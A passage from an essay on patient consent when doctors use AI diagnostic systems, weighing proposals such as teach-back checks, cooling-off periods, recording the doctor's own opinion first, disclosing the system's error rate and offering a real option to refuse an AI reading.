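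Li and colleagues present no patient data, so this design is plausible but untested. The teach-back could reveal that a man thinks the system never errs, but it can't show that he will apply what he has just said. Even physicians trained in AI did worse when its advice was flawed. The opening sentence could also mislead him into thinking that the doctor checked the output, since a human remains responsible even when she only copies it. *Autonomy Challenges in Epigenetic Risk-Stratified Cancer Screening* proposes a similar layered process with decision aids, but acknowledges that there is no guarantee patients will use them.

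Hospitals could also slow the process down. Levy argues that the best way to promote autonomy is to constrain the consent procedure, and Kiener suggests a cooling-off period for patients who feel overwhelmed. A delay would help the man who nodded because he was tired. It would probably do less for someone with a false belief about the system, because the belief will still be there the next day. More time did little to help the puzzle-solvers resist wrong answers.

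Abernethy proposes that doctors ask patients in advance how they want to make a decision. Patients can choose to receive only information, or to have a fuller discussion in which the doctor may challenge their views and recommend a treatment. The doctor presents these options neutrally, explains that patients tend to defer to authority, and lets them change their minds at any time. Abernethy compares this choice to consent to hypnosis, which makes it acceptable for the hypnotist to bypass the person's reasoning.

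A doctor could ask a patient in the same way whether he wants to know when her advice comes from a system, and whether he wants her own opinion first. That would turn a possible lapse into a policy. But Abernethy designed the proposal for end-of-life decisions in which the doctor has time, skill and a trusting relationship with the patient, and calls for empirical tests of it. Even then, a patient who agrees to be influenced by a doctor's advice hasn't obviously agreed to be influenced by a system he has misjudged. He would need to know its error rate before he chose.

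The doctor could record what she would recommend before she sees the system's output. This would address the problem of a patient accepting a judgment that nobody made, since he could learn whether she had reached her own view and whether the system changed it. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which doctors answered first. In one of these, Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians still gave up some correct answers when the system was wrong. The record therefore wouldn't stop the doctor from deferring, but it would show the patient that she had changed her mind, and he could ask why. She might also put less effort into a first opinion that she expected the system to correct, and she can't give one if the software has already marked the suspicious areas on the scan.

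**A real option to refuse.** In *The ménage à trois of healthcare*, Saccà, Turrini and colleagues (2024) want patients to be able to choose or refuse AI at each step of their care. Li and colleagues would offer patients a review by humans alone, without penalty. Some of Smith and Ives's respondents also stressed this choice, though one remarked that most patients would not know AI had been used, which would leave them unable to refuse it. Saccà and colleagues also warn that if many people from one group refuse, the data will represent that group less well, and the systems may work worse for its members.

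Refusal also requires an alternative, and Li and colleagues point out that in some places AI may be the only diagnostic tool. Consent is still possible there. *Informed Consent* discusses a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug. It would be strange to conclude that doctors may not give it to her because she has no decent alternative. One explanation is that an offer undermines voluntariness only if the offer itself unfairly removes options. A clinic that has never had a radiologist adds an option when it offers an AI reading of a scan. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists to save money, and then told patients to take the AI reading or nothing, would be harder to defend.

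A patient with no alternative still needs to know how often the system is wrong. He can then accept its reading knowing it may be mistaken, and ask for a second scan or travel to another hospital if his symptoms don't fit the result.
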